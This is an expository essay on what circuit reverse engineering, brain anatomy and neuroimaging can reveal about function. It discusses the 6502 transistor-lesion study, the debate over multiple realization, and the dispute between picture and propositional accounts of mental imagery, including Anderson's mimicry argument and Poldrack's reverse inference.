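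The undefined instruction codes provide a check on this reading of the decoder. The designers defined only 151 of the 256 possible codes, but programmers tried the others and found that many of them do something. One loads the same number into both the accumulator and register X, because it activates the grid's lines for loading both at the same time. The check isn't fully independent, since the wiki's contributors had worked out part of the grid's encoding by seeing which interpretation made sense, but it is still impressive that the layout explains behaviour nobody designed. Some other undefined codes are harder to explain. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* suggests that understanding them may take a more detailed simulation, because treating transistors as simple switches leaves out some of the physics.

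Someone could also work out what a circuit computes from its layout alone and still not know what it is for. For example, Shirriff traces a small circuit in the 6502 that takes as input the highest bits of two numbers being added and the carry from the bit below. It detects two cases: both high bits are 0 and there is a carry, or both are 1 and there is no carry. The chip needs this circuit because it can use the highest bit to mark negative numbers, which limits values to 127 at most. If a program adds 80 and 80, the result should be 160, but the chip's answer would read as −96. The circuit detects this error, which programmers call overflow.

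Shirriff used existing schematics as well as the photographs to work out the circuit, he said in a comment at Hackaday (2013), a website about electronics projects. Labels that others had put on many of the transistors also helped him find the circuit on the chip.

### Data or prior knowledge

A lack of data can't explain why the neuroscience methods did worse, because Jonas and Kording had the whole wiring diagram and could record every transistor while the chip ran. The engineers relied much more on what they already knew. They knew the 6502's instruction set and what sorts of components to expect. They also knew from its documentation which signal each pin carried, so they could start at the edge of the die and follow a signal inwards.

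A catalogue of components helps most when the chip was built from one. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024) explains that designers can work from a library with a standard layout for each type of gate. On such a chip, the same shape always has the same function. The security company IOActive says that an engineer generally needs to read at most a few dozen gates to map the functions of the whole chip. The 6502's designers drew their chip by hand, so shape is a less reliable guide, and identifying a gate by its connections is safer.

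For a single gate, the catalogue mostly saves time. Anyone who knows how a transistor works can derive the table above, even for an arrangement they have never seen. The catalogue matters more for larger parts, because there are a huge number of ways to group thousands of transistors, and someone who expects an adder knows what to look for. Jonas and Kording make the same point, saying that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. (They did know, of course, but the methods made no use of it.)

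Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a similar experiment three years earlier. His fictional researchers measure a computer's voltages and heat, and study machines damaged by hammer blows. They learn which parts are active in which tasks and can diagnose a broken disk controller, but they still don't know how the computer works. Brown argues that neuroscience lacks a shared theory of mechanisms comparable to circuit theory in engineering. Many models of neurons and brain systems exist, but researchers have no common framework for judging results against them.

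Prior knowledge is therefore the best explanation of the difference, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the catalogue from that of everything else the engineers had. A cleaner test would give only the wiring diagram to people who understand switches but know nothing about computers, and measure how much of the functional organization they could identify.

### Whether the chip was a fair test

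Jonas presented the work at a workshop before publishing it. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people told him they had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

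Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between chips and brains misleading. Evolution produced the brain, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Brains behave variably, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections as they learn. A chip can run any number of programs, while in the brain, Sejnowski says, "the software is the hardware". Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing from chips to brains requires care, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, free of random noise and completely open to experiment.

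Noise and spare circuits make lesions harder to interpret in a brain than in a microprocessor, so these differences don't weaken the case for caution about brain lesions. Software is a more serious difference. No transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong, because the game was in memory, but a group of neurons could be specific to recognizing faces. The chip experiment shows that a lesion can suggest a specialization that doesn't exist, but not how often this happens in brains.

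Another objection is that single transistors are too small a unit. A gate needs several of them, and damage to one may show little about the gate's role in a larger part. According to Neuro4ML, a set of neuroscience teaching materials, disabling several elements at once may be more informative. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling the console's whole graphics chip might show roughly what it does, but they consider locating a function only a first step towards understanding it. They add that damage to a single neuron can noticeably change the behaviour of a worm or a fly. Unit size is probably only part of the problem, because the regional averages used much larger units and still gave a mix of true and false influences.

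The behaviours were also very coarse. The lesion study recorded only whether a game's first frame appeared, and starting a game involves many operations. Neuroscientists usually try to design tasks that isolate one ability. Neuro4ML suggests studying the chip while a player tries to move left, to see how controller input becomes movement on the screen. That wasn't possible at the time because the simulator was too slow for play and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that handles the controller.

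Jonas and Kording could have written a program that repeated a single mathematical operation, and they acknowledge that lesions would then have been more meaningful. They had the microprocessor run games instead, partly because biologists can't control a brain that precisely. That choice is reasonable for testing what they call the "naïve use" of these methods, but it leaves open how much they would recover with better tasks.

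## What brain anatomy shows about mental functions

The engineers who examined the 6502 processor knew what kinds of circuit to look for. Neuroscientists know much less about what to look for in a brain. Some philosophers have concluded from multiple realization that the brain's anatomy reveals little about how the mind is organized.

### The argument for ignoring the brain

The argument goes back to 1967, when Putnam proposed in *The Nature of Mental States* that pain is a functional state rather than a physical and chemical state of the brain. On this view, a state is pain because of how it relates to the senses, behaviour and other states. Putnam modelled an organism as a machine with a table that gives the probability of every next state and movement for each current state and combination of sensory inputs. For example, a hungry animal that smells food might have a 90% chance of approaching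 it. Putnam called this table the system's functional organization, although it lists states rather than parts.

If pain were a brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical state whenever they felt pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. The same would have to hold for hunger and every other psychological state, so a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam granted that evolution might produce such matches, since octopuses and mammals have nearly identical eyes that evolved from different kinds of cells. But he thought there was very likely at least one exception. He also pointed out that when two animals behave alike, we have some reason to expect similar functional organization and much less reason to expect similar physical details.

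Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point to other fields. Economists look for laws about monetary exchange, which people carry out with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. These have nothing interesting in common physically, so a physical description would not help an economist. Fodor suspected that psychology was similar. If nervous systems achieve the same psychological end by many different neurological means, he wrote, the attempt to pair brain structures with psychological functions is "foredoomed". He accepted that whether they do so is an empirical question.

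Together, these ideas suggest an argument that brain anatomy is irrelevant to psychology:

1. Mental kinds, such as pain and memory, are functional kinds.
2. Physically different things can realize the same functional kind.
3. Therefore, facts about the brain reveal little about the organization of the mind.

This conclusion is stronger than the ones Putnam and Fodor defended. Putnam argued that mental states are not identical to brain states, and Fodor argued that psychology does not reduce to neurology. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the strongest versions of the view that grew out of their work imply that cognitive scientists cannot and should not use neuroscience as a guide. Fodor later came close to saying this himself in a 1999 essay in the London Review of Books, where he wondered why anybody cares where mental functions are located, given the cost of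 brain imaging.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. Even if a function may be realized in many ways, examining the actual structure may still identify it. Engineers can build a NAND gate from transistors, relays or vacuum tubes, but the layout of the NAND gate on the 6502 processor still rules out NOR. Whether a structure identifies a function depends on whether the same structure could also realize a rival function.

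Suppose there are two hypotheses about what a piece of brain tissue does. Each function has 1,000 equally likely realizations, 100 of which could realize either function (these figures are invented). If the first hypothesis is true, the tissue has a 90% chance of having a structure that rules out the second, and a 10% chance of having a shared structure, for which the likelihood ratio is 1. These chances would be the same if each function had a million realizations and the same proportion were shared.

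So the argument needs another premise. One possible premise is that the realizations of different functions overlap almost completely, but nobody has shown this. A more plausible one is that investigators can't tell which structures go with which functions. Engineers can work out what a gate does from the behaviour of its transistors, but neuroscientists usually have to study a structure in some people or animals and then assume that it does the same thing in others. If brains varied enough in how they realized mental functions, findings from some brains would not apply to others. The possibility of silicon minds or intelligent aliens is irrelevant to whether actual brains vary that much.

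### How anatomists divide up the brain

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, replied to the multiple realizability argument by looking at how neuroscientists work. They pointed out that the "brain state" in the philosophical debate is something of a fiction. Neuroscientists talk about activity in a particular part of the brain. Because a brain has no borders marked on it, they first have to decide what the parts are.

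Korbinian Brodmann drew the best-known map of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, in the early twentieth century. New stains had made individual neurons visible. Most of the cortex has six layers, but the types of cell and the thickness of the layers differ from place to place. Brodmann drew borders where they changed and divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He also studied 55 species of mammal and gave areas in different species the same number when he thought they corresponded. He used only anatomical criteria, but he wrote that his ultimate goal was a theory of function, and he used cell types because he expected them to matter for what an area does.

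Later maps mix anatomy with other evidence. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque, a monkey, in a region that Brodmann had mostly covered with three. Bechtel and Mundale describe their three main criteria:

- **Architecture** is Brodmann's criterion, the types and layering of cells. It helped to identify only a minority of the areas.
- **Topography** is the way an area preserves the layout of the visual scene, so that neighbouring points in the scene affect neighbouring points in the area. It helped to identify about half of them.
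- **Connectivity** is the pattern of connections with other areas. It helped to identify nearly all of them.

Connections also allowed Jonas and Kording's algorithm to find real groups among the 6502's transistors. It makes sense that connections are more useful than cell types, because a brain area can only process information that reaches it.

These criteria show that two areas are different parts, but not what either part does. Researchers need other evidence for that, and much of it is already built into the maps. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, separates anatomical areas, such as Brodmann's area 44, from cognitive areas, such as Broca's area, whose names refer to both a place and a function. Felleman and Van Essen's map is of the cognitive kind, because they also used the responses of single neurons and the effects of damage and electrical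 stimulation to draw it. It would be circular to treat the match between such a map's areas and visual functions as a new discovery.

The pairings can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century Paul Broca studied a patient who could say only the syllable "tan" and linked his loss of speech to damage in part of the left frontal lobe, now called Broca's area. Figdor reports that researchers now think speech production involves a wider set of areas. Broca's area also seems to be involved in visual search and in the grammar of language and music. Someone who relied on Broca's original pairing would overestimate the area's role in speech and miss much of what else it does.

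Bechtel and Mundale rely heavily on comparisons between species. Researchers study vision in macaques because they expect the results to apply to people, and Brodmann's numbering of brain areas makes sense only if different mammals have corresponding areas. Such comparisons have been successful, which would be surprising if each species realized vision in its own way.

Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, argues that this is the wrong sort of evidence, because macaques and humans inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that vision has to be realized in this way. A proper test would compare traits that evolved independently, like the eyes of octopuses and mammals. Kim's objection is a good one if the question is Putnam's, which concerns all creatures that could feel pain. It matters less if we want to use macaque anatomy to learn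 about human vision, because common ancestry makes that inference reasonable.

### The two visual pathways

Bechtel and Mundale's main example of anatomy guiding psychology is the division of vision into two pathways. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin distinguished two main routes that visual information takes through a monkey's cortex. They proposed that the "what" pathway analyses properties such as an object's size, colour, texture and shape, while the "where" pathway processes its location.

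The evidence came largely from experiments in the 1970s in which Pohl and others damaged parts of monkeys' brains. Monkeys with damage to one part of the "where" pathway, for example, could no longer use a visual landmark to choose the right place to respond. In 1988 Margaret Livingstone and David Hubel tried to extend the division back towards the eye by linking the two pathways to two streams, one of large cells and one of small cells, in the relay station between the eye and the cortex.

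Bechtel and Mundale say that neuroanatomy suggested dividing vision into two systems, and that researchers would probably not have proposed this from behaviour alone. This seems right for healthy animals. A monkey that reaches for a grape has both recognized it and located it, and it could have done so with one visual system or two. But anatomy didn't show what the pathways were for. Researchers learned that mostly by damaging them and watching how the monkeys behaved.

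The lesion evidence is better than the evidence from disabling transistors in the 6502, because the researchers gave the monkeys tasks that isolate an ability. But as Bechtel and Mundale acknowledge, losing an ability after damage to an area doesn't prove that the area performed it. Damage to the "where" pathway could impair the use of landmarks by cutting off information that another area needs.

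More detailed anatomy then made the division look too simple. Among 32 areas there are 32 × 31 = 992 possible one-way connections, and Felleman and Van Essen's work indicated that about a third of these exist, most of them in reciprocal pairs. Many join areas in different pathways. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that there are different processing streams, roughly where Ungerleider and Mishkin put them, but that the streams are not sharply separate. On their revised account, early areas handle different kinds of information about the scene, and later areas solve particular problems, such as coordinating the movement of a limb. The neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale had also revised the account of what the pathways do, arguing that the "where" pathway mainly guides actions such as reaching and grasping.

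The cross-connections are evidence against two isolated systems, but weaker evidence against two specialized systems that share some information. A wiring map shows that a signal could pass between two areas, but not how often it does or how much effect it has. Milner and Goodale's proposal is even harder to test by anatomy, because a pathway for locating objects and a pathway for reaching towards them would both need information about position and could have much the same connections.

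### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

If brains are so similar, it is odd that multiple realization ever seemed obvious. Bechtel and Mundale think it did because philosophers described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers counted a hungry human and a hungry octopus as in the same mental state, because both look for food, but counted any difference between their brains as a difference in realization. If both kinds of state are described finely, the human and the octopus are in different mental states as well as different brain states, because they look for different foods in different ways. With coarse descriptions of both, the two animals might share a mental state and a type of brain activity. In either case, they argue, mental states and brain states would match one to one.

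Weiskopf replies in *The functional unity of special science kinds* that matching the grain doesn't guarantee such a match, because several coarse types of mechanism may perform one coarse function. His example is lateral inhibition, in which active cells in the eye suppress their neighbours.

Suppose a row of cells receives light of brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each cell's output is its own input minus a fifth of the sum of its two neighbours' inputs. Away from the edge, a cell on the dark side gives 10 − 4 = 6 and a cell on the bright side gives 20 − 8 = 12. The cells on either side of the edge give 10 − 6 = 4 and 20 − 6 = 14. This larger difference in output at the edge makes the edge easier to detect.

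Horseshoe crabs and mammals both perform lateral inhibition, but with different parts. The crab's eye has about 1,000 light-sensing units, and nerve fibres from each unit branch out to inhibit the units around it. In a mammal, the inhibition seems to start in horizontal cells, which link neighbouring receptors in a layered retina. The two eyes use different chemical messengers, and the mammal's horizontal cells are also connected electrically, so they can act together as a sheet. Engineers have built silicon chips that perform lateral inhibition without chemical messengers. Neuroscientists would recognize these differences for their own reasons, so counting these as different mechanisms isn't arbitrary.

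Lateral inhibition is also the standard explanation of Mach bands, the light and dark stripes that many animals see at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. Weiskopf notes that this explanation may be wrong. Simple versions of it, like the sums above, also predict bands at a sharp edge, where people don't seem to see them. But his argument doesn't depend on this explanation, because the crab and the mammal share lateral inhibition whether or not it causes the bands.

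This is a convincing case of multiple realization, but it does little to show that anatomy is uninformative. In both eyes, the inhibition depends on connections between neighbouring cells, and someone who knew which connections were inhibitory could work out the effect on edges. Weiskopf himself argues that researchers benefit from knowing that a function has several possible mechanisms. They can list the candidates and rule some out by checking for the side effects, anatomy and responses to intervention expected of each.

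The history of the crab's eye shows how hard it can be to infer function from wiring. Hartline and Ratliff had described the inhibition by 1957. In 1985 Fehrenbach mapped every branch and synapse (a junction between neurons) among five of the crab's units, and described the fibres as a "seemingly random tangle". Someone who began with that tangle probably would not have guessed that it sharpened edges.

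### How common multiple realization is

How far researchers can generalize from one brain to another depends on how often brains realize the same function differently. Bechtel and Mundale think such differences are rare, at least among the animals neuroscientists usually compare. One of their reasons is that researchers who study brain damage assume that a given area does the same thing in everyone.

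Kenneth Aizawa objects to this reasoning in *Brain lesions and multiple realization*. A function could occur in the same place in every brain and still depend on a different arrangement of neurons in each. A car's tailpipe is always at the end of the exhaust system, he says, but manufacturers build tailpipes in many ways. Commenters on his post replied that anatomists define an area by how its cells are organized as well as by its location, which limits how much the arrangement can vary. That is true of areas with distinctive layers, but two pieces of cortex could have the same layers and differ in their detailed connections. A shared location is therefore reasonable evidence of what an area does in the next patient, but much weaker evidence of how the area does it.

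Researchers also have to decide which differences between brains matter. When they found that some brain damage impairs memory for facts while other damage impairs memory for skills, they divided memory into two kinds. Aizawa and Gillett (2011), in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, use colour vision to show that scientists don't always divide a kind when they discover different realizations of it, contrary to what critics of multiple realization have suggested.

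People with normal colour vision have three types of cone, the cells in the eye that respond to colour. The light-absorbing pigment in the "red" cones comes in two common versions, which differ in one amino acid. About 44% of people have the version that absorbs light best at a wavelength of 552.4 nanometres, and about 56% have the version that absorbs best at 556.7. The pigment in the "green" cones also has two common versions, so there are four combinations. Vision scientists still classify people with any of the four as having normal colour vision, because they can all read the numbers hidden in the coloured dots of the Ishihara test.

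The difference in pigment shows up in a finer test, in which subjects adjust a mixture of red and green light until it matches a yellow one. People with different pigments choose different mixtures. A person's pigment is therefore evidence about which mixture they will choose, but not about whether they will pass the Ishihara test. Scientists treat the different choices as individual variation within normal colour vision. They ignore other differences, such as small variations in the speed of chemical reactions inside a cone, when these don't affect which colours a person can tell apart. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that psychologists, working with neuroscientists, decide whether a physical difference divides a mental kind, and that the physical facts alone don't settle it.

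Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have tried to say when two realizations differ enough to count as distinct. Two mechanical watches don't qualify if one runs slightly slow and the other slightly fast because of the length of their springs, but a digital watch is a different realization because it differs from them in many ways that have nothing to do with running fast or slow. Weiskopf accepts this requirement and argues that the eyes of crabs and mammals meet it. Shapiro thinks lateral inhibition keeps evolving in such eyes because there are few good ways to process an image, and that brains will therefore tend to resemble one another. Weiskopf answers that there may be few good strategies but many ways to build each one.

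Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, conclude that multiple realization is relatively uncommon in nature. They think psychology can be a separate science without it, because psychologists can give causal explanations by finding factors that make a difference to what people do. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, they suggest that philosophers find multiple realization obvious because they compare the mind to software, which can run on many machines. But a process that can be described as computation isn't always one. Digestion can be described as a function from undigested food to digested food, but nobody thinks the stomach is a computer.

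Nobody has counted enough cases to settle how common multiple realization is, and Weiskopf says that a full answer will require better models of cognitive systems. The dispute matters less for closely related animals, because nearly all of these writers accept that a macaque's visual areas are a useful guide to a human's. They disagree mostly about distant relatives and about details finer than a brain area.

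### What similar tissue shows

The opposite problem also arises in the cortex, where one kind of tissue serves many functions. The areas for sight, hearing and touch have the same basic arrangement of layers. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the whole cortex performs the same basic operation, and that its areas differ in function mainly because they have different inputs and outputs. If he was right, someone who discovered the algorithm used in one area would know most of the algorithm used in the others.

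We would expect similar tissue across the cortex whether it used a single algorithm or built many from the same components, much as the 6502's designers made both registers and an adder from one type of transistor. The similarity is therefore weak evidence for one algorithm over many. It is better evidence against the idea that each mental ability needs its own type of tissue, which would lead us to expect obvious differences between areas.

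The cortex also looks more uniform in a coarse description than in a fine one. Most of it has six layers, but its cells and layers vary enough that Brodmann divided it into 47 areas. Some of these differences may be adjustments to a shared procedure, such as extra cells where there is more input to handle, and others may reflect different procedures. The anatomy alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Felleman and Van Essen could identify most of the 32 visual areas by their connections but only a minority by their tissue, which suggests that connections matter at least as much.

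A more direct test is to give an area different inputs. Sharma and colleagues (2000) and von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally develops into auditory cortex. The ferrets could use this cortex to see, although not as well as normal ferrets. This is hard to explain if auditory cortex is suited only to hearing. It fits Mountcastle's view, but also the view that the cortex can learn different algorithms for different inputs.

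The ferrets' poor vision could mean that auditory cortex differs from visual cortex in ways that new inputs can't overcome, or that the rewired connections carried less information than normal ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Shapiro used the deficit to question whether the ferrets were a case of multiple realization, since their vision was not clearly the same ability as normal vision. He also pointed out that the rewired cortex had developed some anatomical features of normal visual cortex. Polger similarly argues that the rewired area works much as visual cortex does, so it isn't a different way of realizing sight.

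This change in the tissue makes it harder to use the ferrets as evidence that anatomy doesn't matter. The cortex's structure changed along with its function, which suggests that some features of the tissue depend on the signals it receives as it develops. Someone who found those features in an unlabelled piece of adult ferret cortex would have some reason to think that it processed vision, even if it came from the part of the brain that normally handles sound.

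## Whether brain scans can settle the debate over mental imagery

When someone asks how many windows your home has, you may picture the building and count them. Psychologists agree that most people have this experience but disagree about the representations that produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that writers use "mental imagery" both for the experience and for the picture-like representations that might produce it, and often confuse the two.

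Stephen Kosslyn defended the picture-like view, that the brain represents an imagined scene in something like a grid of points, where neighbouring points stand for neighbouring parts of the scene. Zenon Pylyshyn defended the sentence-like or propositional view, that the brain uses a set of statements, such as "the door is between two windows". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, stresses that these statements are abstract and not in English or any other language. They can be true or false, and rules govern how their parts combine. In Marr's terms, the dispute is about the algorithm, since neurons could presumably implement either kind of representation.

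### The timing experiments

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape or were mirror images. The time people took to recognize a matching pair rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0° to more than four seconds at 180°. Lynn Cooper and Shepard later found that people took longer to tell a normal letter from a reversed one when the letter was tilted further from upright.

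Kosslyn and colleagues published their map-scanning experiments in 1978, and textbooks such as *Theories of Mental Representation* still use them to introduce the debate. People memorized a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark, and pressed a button when they had mentally travelled to another. The farther apart the two landmarks were, the longer this took. Distance made no difference when people only had to say whether a landmark was on the map, without scanning their image for it.

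Picture theorists explained both results in the same way. They said the mind turns an image through the angles in between, or moves attention across it, and takes longer when the angle or distance is greater. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued that if mental images were sentence-like representations, turning an object by 180° should be easier than turning it by 45°, because a 180° turn only requires swapping left with right and top with bottom, while a 45° turn requires more complicated substitutions. But people take longer to mentally turn an object by 180°.

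Anderson replied that the picture theory doesn't explain the gradual turning either. A computer needs no more time to rotate a grid by 180° than by 10°, so a picture theorist has to assume that the mind works in small steps, and a propositional theorist can assume the same. He made a similar point about Kosslyn's finding that people are slower to confirm a detail of an object when they picture the object small. The small image may be too coarse to show the detail, or people may retrieve fewer statements when they think of something small.

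Pylyshyn explained the map results differently. People know that looking across a greater distance takes longer, and they may reproduce the delay when asked to imagine doing so. He reported that distance had no effect when people imagined a light turning off at one place on a map and another turning on elsewhere. This suggests that the delay depends partly on what people are trying to imagine, although a picture theorist can answer that attention doesn't always have to cross an image to reach another part of it.

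### How one representation can mimic another

Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not decide the dispute, because a theorist can make up for a change in the representation by changing the process that uses it. He illustrated this with the tilted letter.

Suppose one model represents the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It rotates the grid by 10° at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. Another model has a list of statements about the letter's lines and corners, including one that gives its tilt, such as "the letter is tilted by 120°". It reduces the tilt by 10° at a time until it reaches zero, then makes the comparison. If each step takes 20 milliseconds and everything else takes 500 (these figures are invented), either model takes 500 + 12 × 20 = 740 milliseconds for a tilt of 120°. Either model could also make the whole turn in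 one step.

| Representation | Time for tilts of 60°, 120° and 180°, in steps of 10° | Time for the same tilts, in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of squares | 620, 740 and 860 ms | 520 ms each |
| List of statements | 620, 740 and 860 ms | 520 ms each |

The times show whether the model turns the letter gradually, but not whether it uses a grid or a list.

Anderson proved that this can happen with a wide range of representations. Let I be a picture-like representation, T the process that changes it, and f a rule that translates pictures into statements. The reverse rule, f⁻¹, translates statements back into pictures. A propositional model can then use a process T\* that translates its statements into a picture, applies T, and translates the result back into statements:

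T\*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I))

So the propositional model always reaches the translation of the picture model's result. It can produce the same responses by translating its final statements back into a picture and using the picture model's rule for responding. The formula guarantees only that some matching process exists, and there may be a much simpler one. In the letter example, the propositional model just changes the angle, without needing a picture.

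The proof requires the translation to preserve every distinction the original model makes. A list that records only that the hut is left of the well can't mimic a map that also records how far apart they are. The mimic must also be as fast as the original. A mimic that translates, rotates and translates back in the time the picture model takes to rotate needs faster parts. Anderson allowed theorists to assume such parts. He accepted that knowledge of physiology could rule out this assumption, but thought nobody knew enough to do so.

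The proof also doesn't show that the timing results were equally probable on both views. Suppose 80% of reasonable picture models turn objects gradually, but only 40% of reasonable propositional models do. The rotation results would then favour the picture view by a likelihood ratio of 2, even though some propositional models fit them perfectly. But nobody had a good way to estimate those percentages, and Anderson thought the gradual steps were equally arbitrary in both kinds of model.

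### Moore's theorem and the replies to Anderson

The mathematician Edward Moore had proved a related limit in 1956. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states, in which each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, quotes Moore's result that for any such machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same outcome, although some further experiment could tell them apart.

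Suppose a box prints a 0 each time someone presses its button. After 1,000 presses, it might be a box that always prints 0, or one that will print a 1 on the 1,001st press. Another press would distinguish between these two, but if it produced a 0, the box might still print a 1 on the 1,002nd. Fields explains that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but not that it has no more.

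Looking inside the box can remove this uncertainty. Suppose an engineer establishes that it has at most 1,000 possible states. It must then return to an earlier state within 1,000 presses and repeat itself from there, so if it prints 0 a thousand times in a row, it will always print 0.

Anderson's rival models are harder to tell apart, because they respond alike in every experiment. Suppose a box switches between two internal states when someone presses a button, but prints 0 in both. Pressing the button would never distinguish it from a box with only one state, though someone who opened it might see the difference.

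In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) denied that Anderson's theorem supported Anderson's conclusion. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that the states of rival theories can be reversibly translated into each other. This objection works when the theories disagree about what information the mind keeps, but not in the letter example. Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional models are as credible as image models just because they can account for data that support image models.

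Pylyshyn agreed with Anderson that one can test a representation only together with a process, but he replied in 1979 that a model should explain the results, not just match them. If theorists can give a process whatever speed the data require, the match explains very little. This is a good reason to prefer models whose assumptions have independent support, but in 1978 neither side had much of it.

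Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether the mind uses different codes for words and for visual information, but not what those codes are like. He thought observing the brain could in principle show that too, for instance if someone saw a grid of activity on the brain's surface in the shape of the imagined object. The evidence at the time was much less direct. It suggested that the right side of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, but the right side could still be storing visual information as sentence-like descriptions.

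### When a scan can test a psychological theory

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), now the most common method for observing a working human brain, uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate how active each region is. Some psychologists doubt that it can decide between their theories. Page (2006), in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, points out that most cognitive theories describe the steps of a mental process without predicting where in the brain those steps happen. He imagines receiving a spreadsheet that pairs each stage of word production with a brain area, and then a corrected version the next day because the columns were misaligned. Page suggests that the correction would not change anyone's view of how people produce words.

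Page concedes that locating a function could help indirectly, by showing other researchers which tissue to examine. He also warns that activity in a region doesn't show that the region contributes to the behaviour. The fMRI signal reflects a region's input and internal processing more than its output. A region could therefore appear active because other regions are suppressing it, or because it is receiving signals that make no difference to the task.

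In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Max Coltheart makes a related criticism of what he calls the "consistency fallacy", which is counting a scan as support for a theory merely because the two are consistent. A scan supports a theory only if the experiment could have produced a result that counted against the theory. A cognitive theory predicts scan results only when combined with extra assumptions about how mental processes relate to the brain, so the test is only as good as those assumptions.

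In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, Henson (2006) describes a test for cases where one theory claims that two tasks involve different processes and a rival claims that they involve more or less of the same process. If the tasks produce different patterns of activity, and not just stronger and weaker versions of one pattern, the result favours the first theory. Researchers can use the test without knowing what any of the active regions do. It requires only the weak assumption that the brain won't use different regions for the same process within one experiment. Page's counterexample is that high and low tones activate different parts of the auditory cortex, although the brain may detect both in the same way.

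Henson's own research shows how easily such an inference can change. People sometimes recognize a word because they remember seeing it earlier, and sometimes because it just seems familiar. Some psychologists think these are two kinds of memory, while others think they are stronger and weaker memories of one kind. Henson and his colleagues found that a region near the back of the brain was more active for remembered words and a region in the right frontal lobe was more active for those that only seemed familiar, which seemed to support the view that there are two kinds of memory.

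They then asked people how confident they were. The frontal region was most active when people were unsure, whether or not they had seen the word before, so it may have helped check uncertain answers. A single kind of memory that varies in strength, plus a checking process, could therefore explain both experiments. Henson says later studies controlled for such decisions and still found differences between the two kinds of recognition.

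*Is the brain irrelevant to psychology?* (Jarrett, 2008) summarizes two further examples from the language researcher Peter Hagoort. An out-of-place word, as in a sentence about spreading warm bread with socks, produces a negative electrical signal at the scalp after about 400 milliseconds. A grammatical mistake produces a positive signal after about 600 milliseconds, even in a nonsense sentence. Hagoort takes this as evidence that people process meaning and grammar separately. The difference counts against a single process that treats every surprise alike, but one language system could respond differently to two kinds of mistake.

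The other example is a study in which people rated a smell differently when it was labelled "cheese" than when it was labelled "body odour". The label also changed activity in the brain's smell centre. Hagoort argues that a behavioural experiment would not easily have shown that language affects smell at such an early stage. That seems right, but the scan alone can't show whether this activity changed people's ratings or was only a side effect.

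### Inferring a mental process from an active region

Many researchers reason in the other direction, from activity in a region to the mental process behind it. In one study, part of the brain associated with reward was more active in mother rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference. Its strength depends on how often other processes activate the same region, and on how likely the process was to begin with:

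P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

Poldrack applied this formula to Broca's area, which researchers have long associated with language. He counted how many of the 3,222 experimental comparisons in a database showed activity in a 20 mm wide cube of tissue in that area.

| | Active | Not active | Share active |
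|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.191 / 0.085, or about 2.3. If the chance that a task involved language was 50% beforehand, activity in this region raises it to 69%. If the chance was only 20%, it rises to 36%. Finding no activity is even less informative, since 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others found none. It lowers a 50% chance only to 47%.

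The result also depends on the size of the region. Poldrack found a ratio of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Findings about "Broca's area" as a whole may therefore be weaker evidence than findings about one small part of it. He cautions that the database's categories, such as "language" and "memory", are much coarser than the processes psychologists want to identify. The percentages also depend on which experiments researchers chose to run and publish.

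### Imagery and the early visual cortex

The early visual cortex, which includes the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, seemed a promising place to look for picture-like representations. Like many visual areas, it preserves the layout of what a person sees in a distorted map. In 1982 Roger Tootell and colleagues showed a monkey a pattern of rings and spokes and found a warped copy of it in the activity of the monkey's visual cortex. This is close to the grid that Anderson had imagined, although the monkey was looking at the pattern rather than imagining it.

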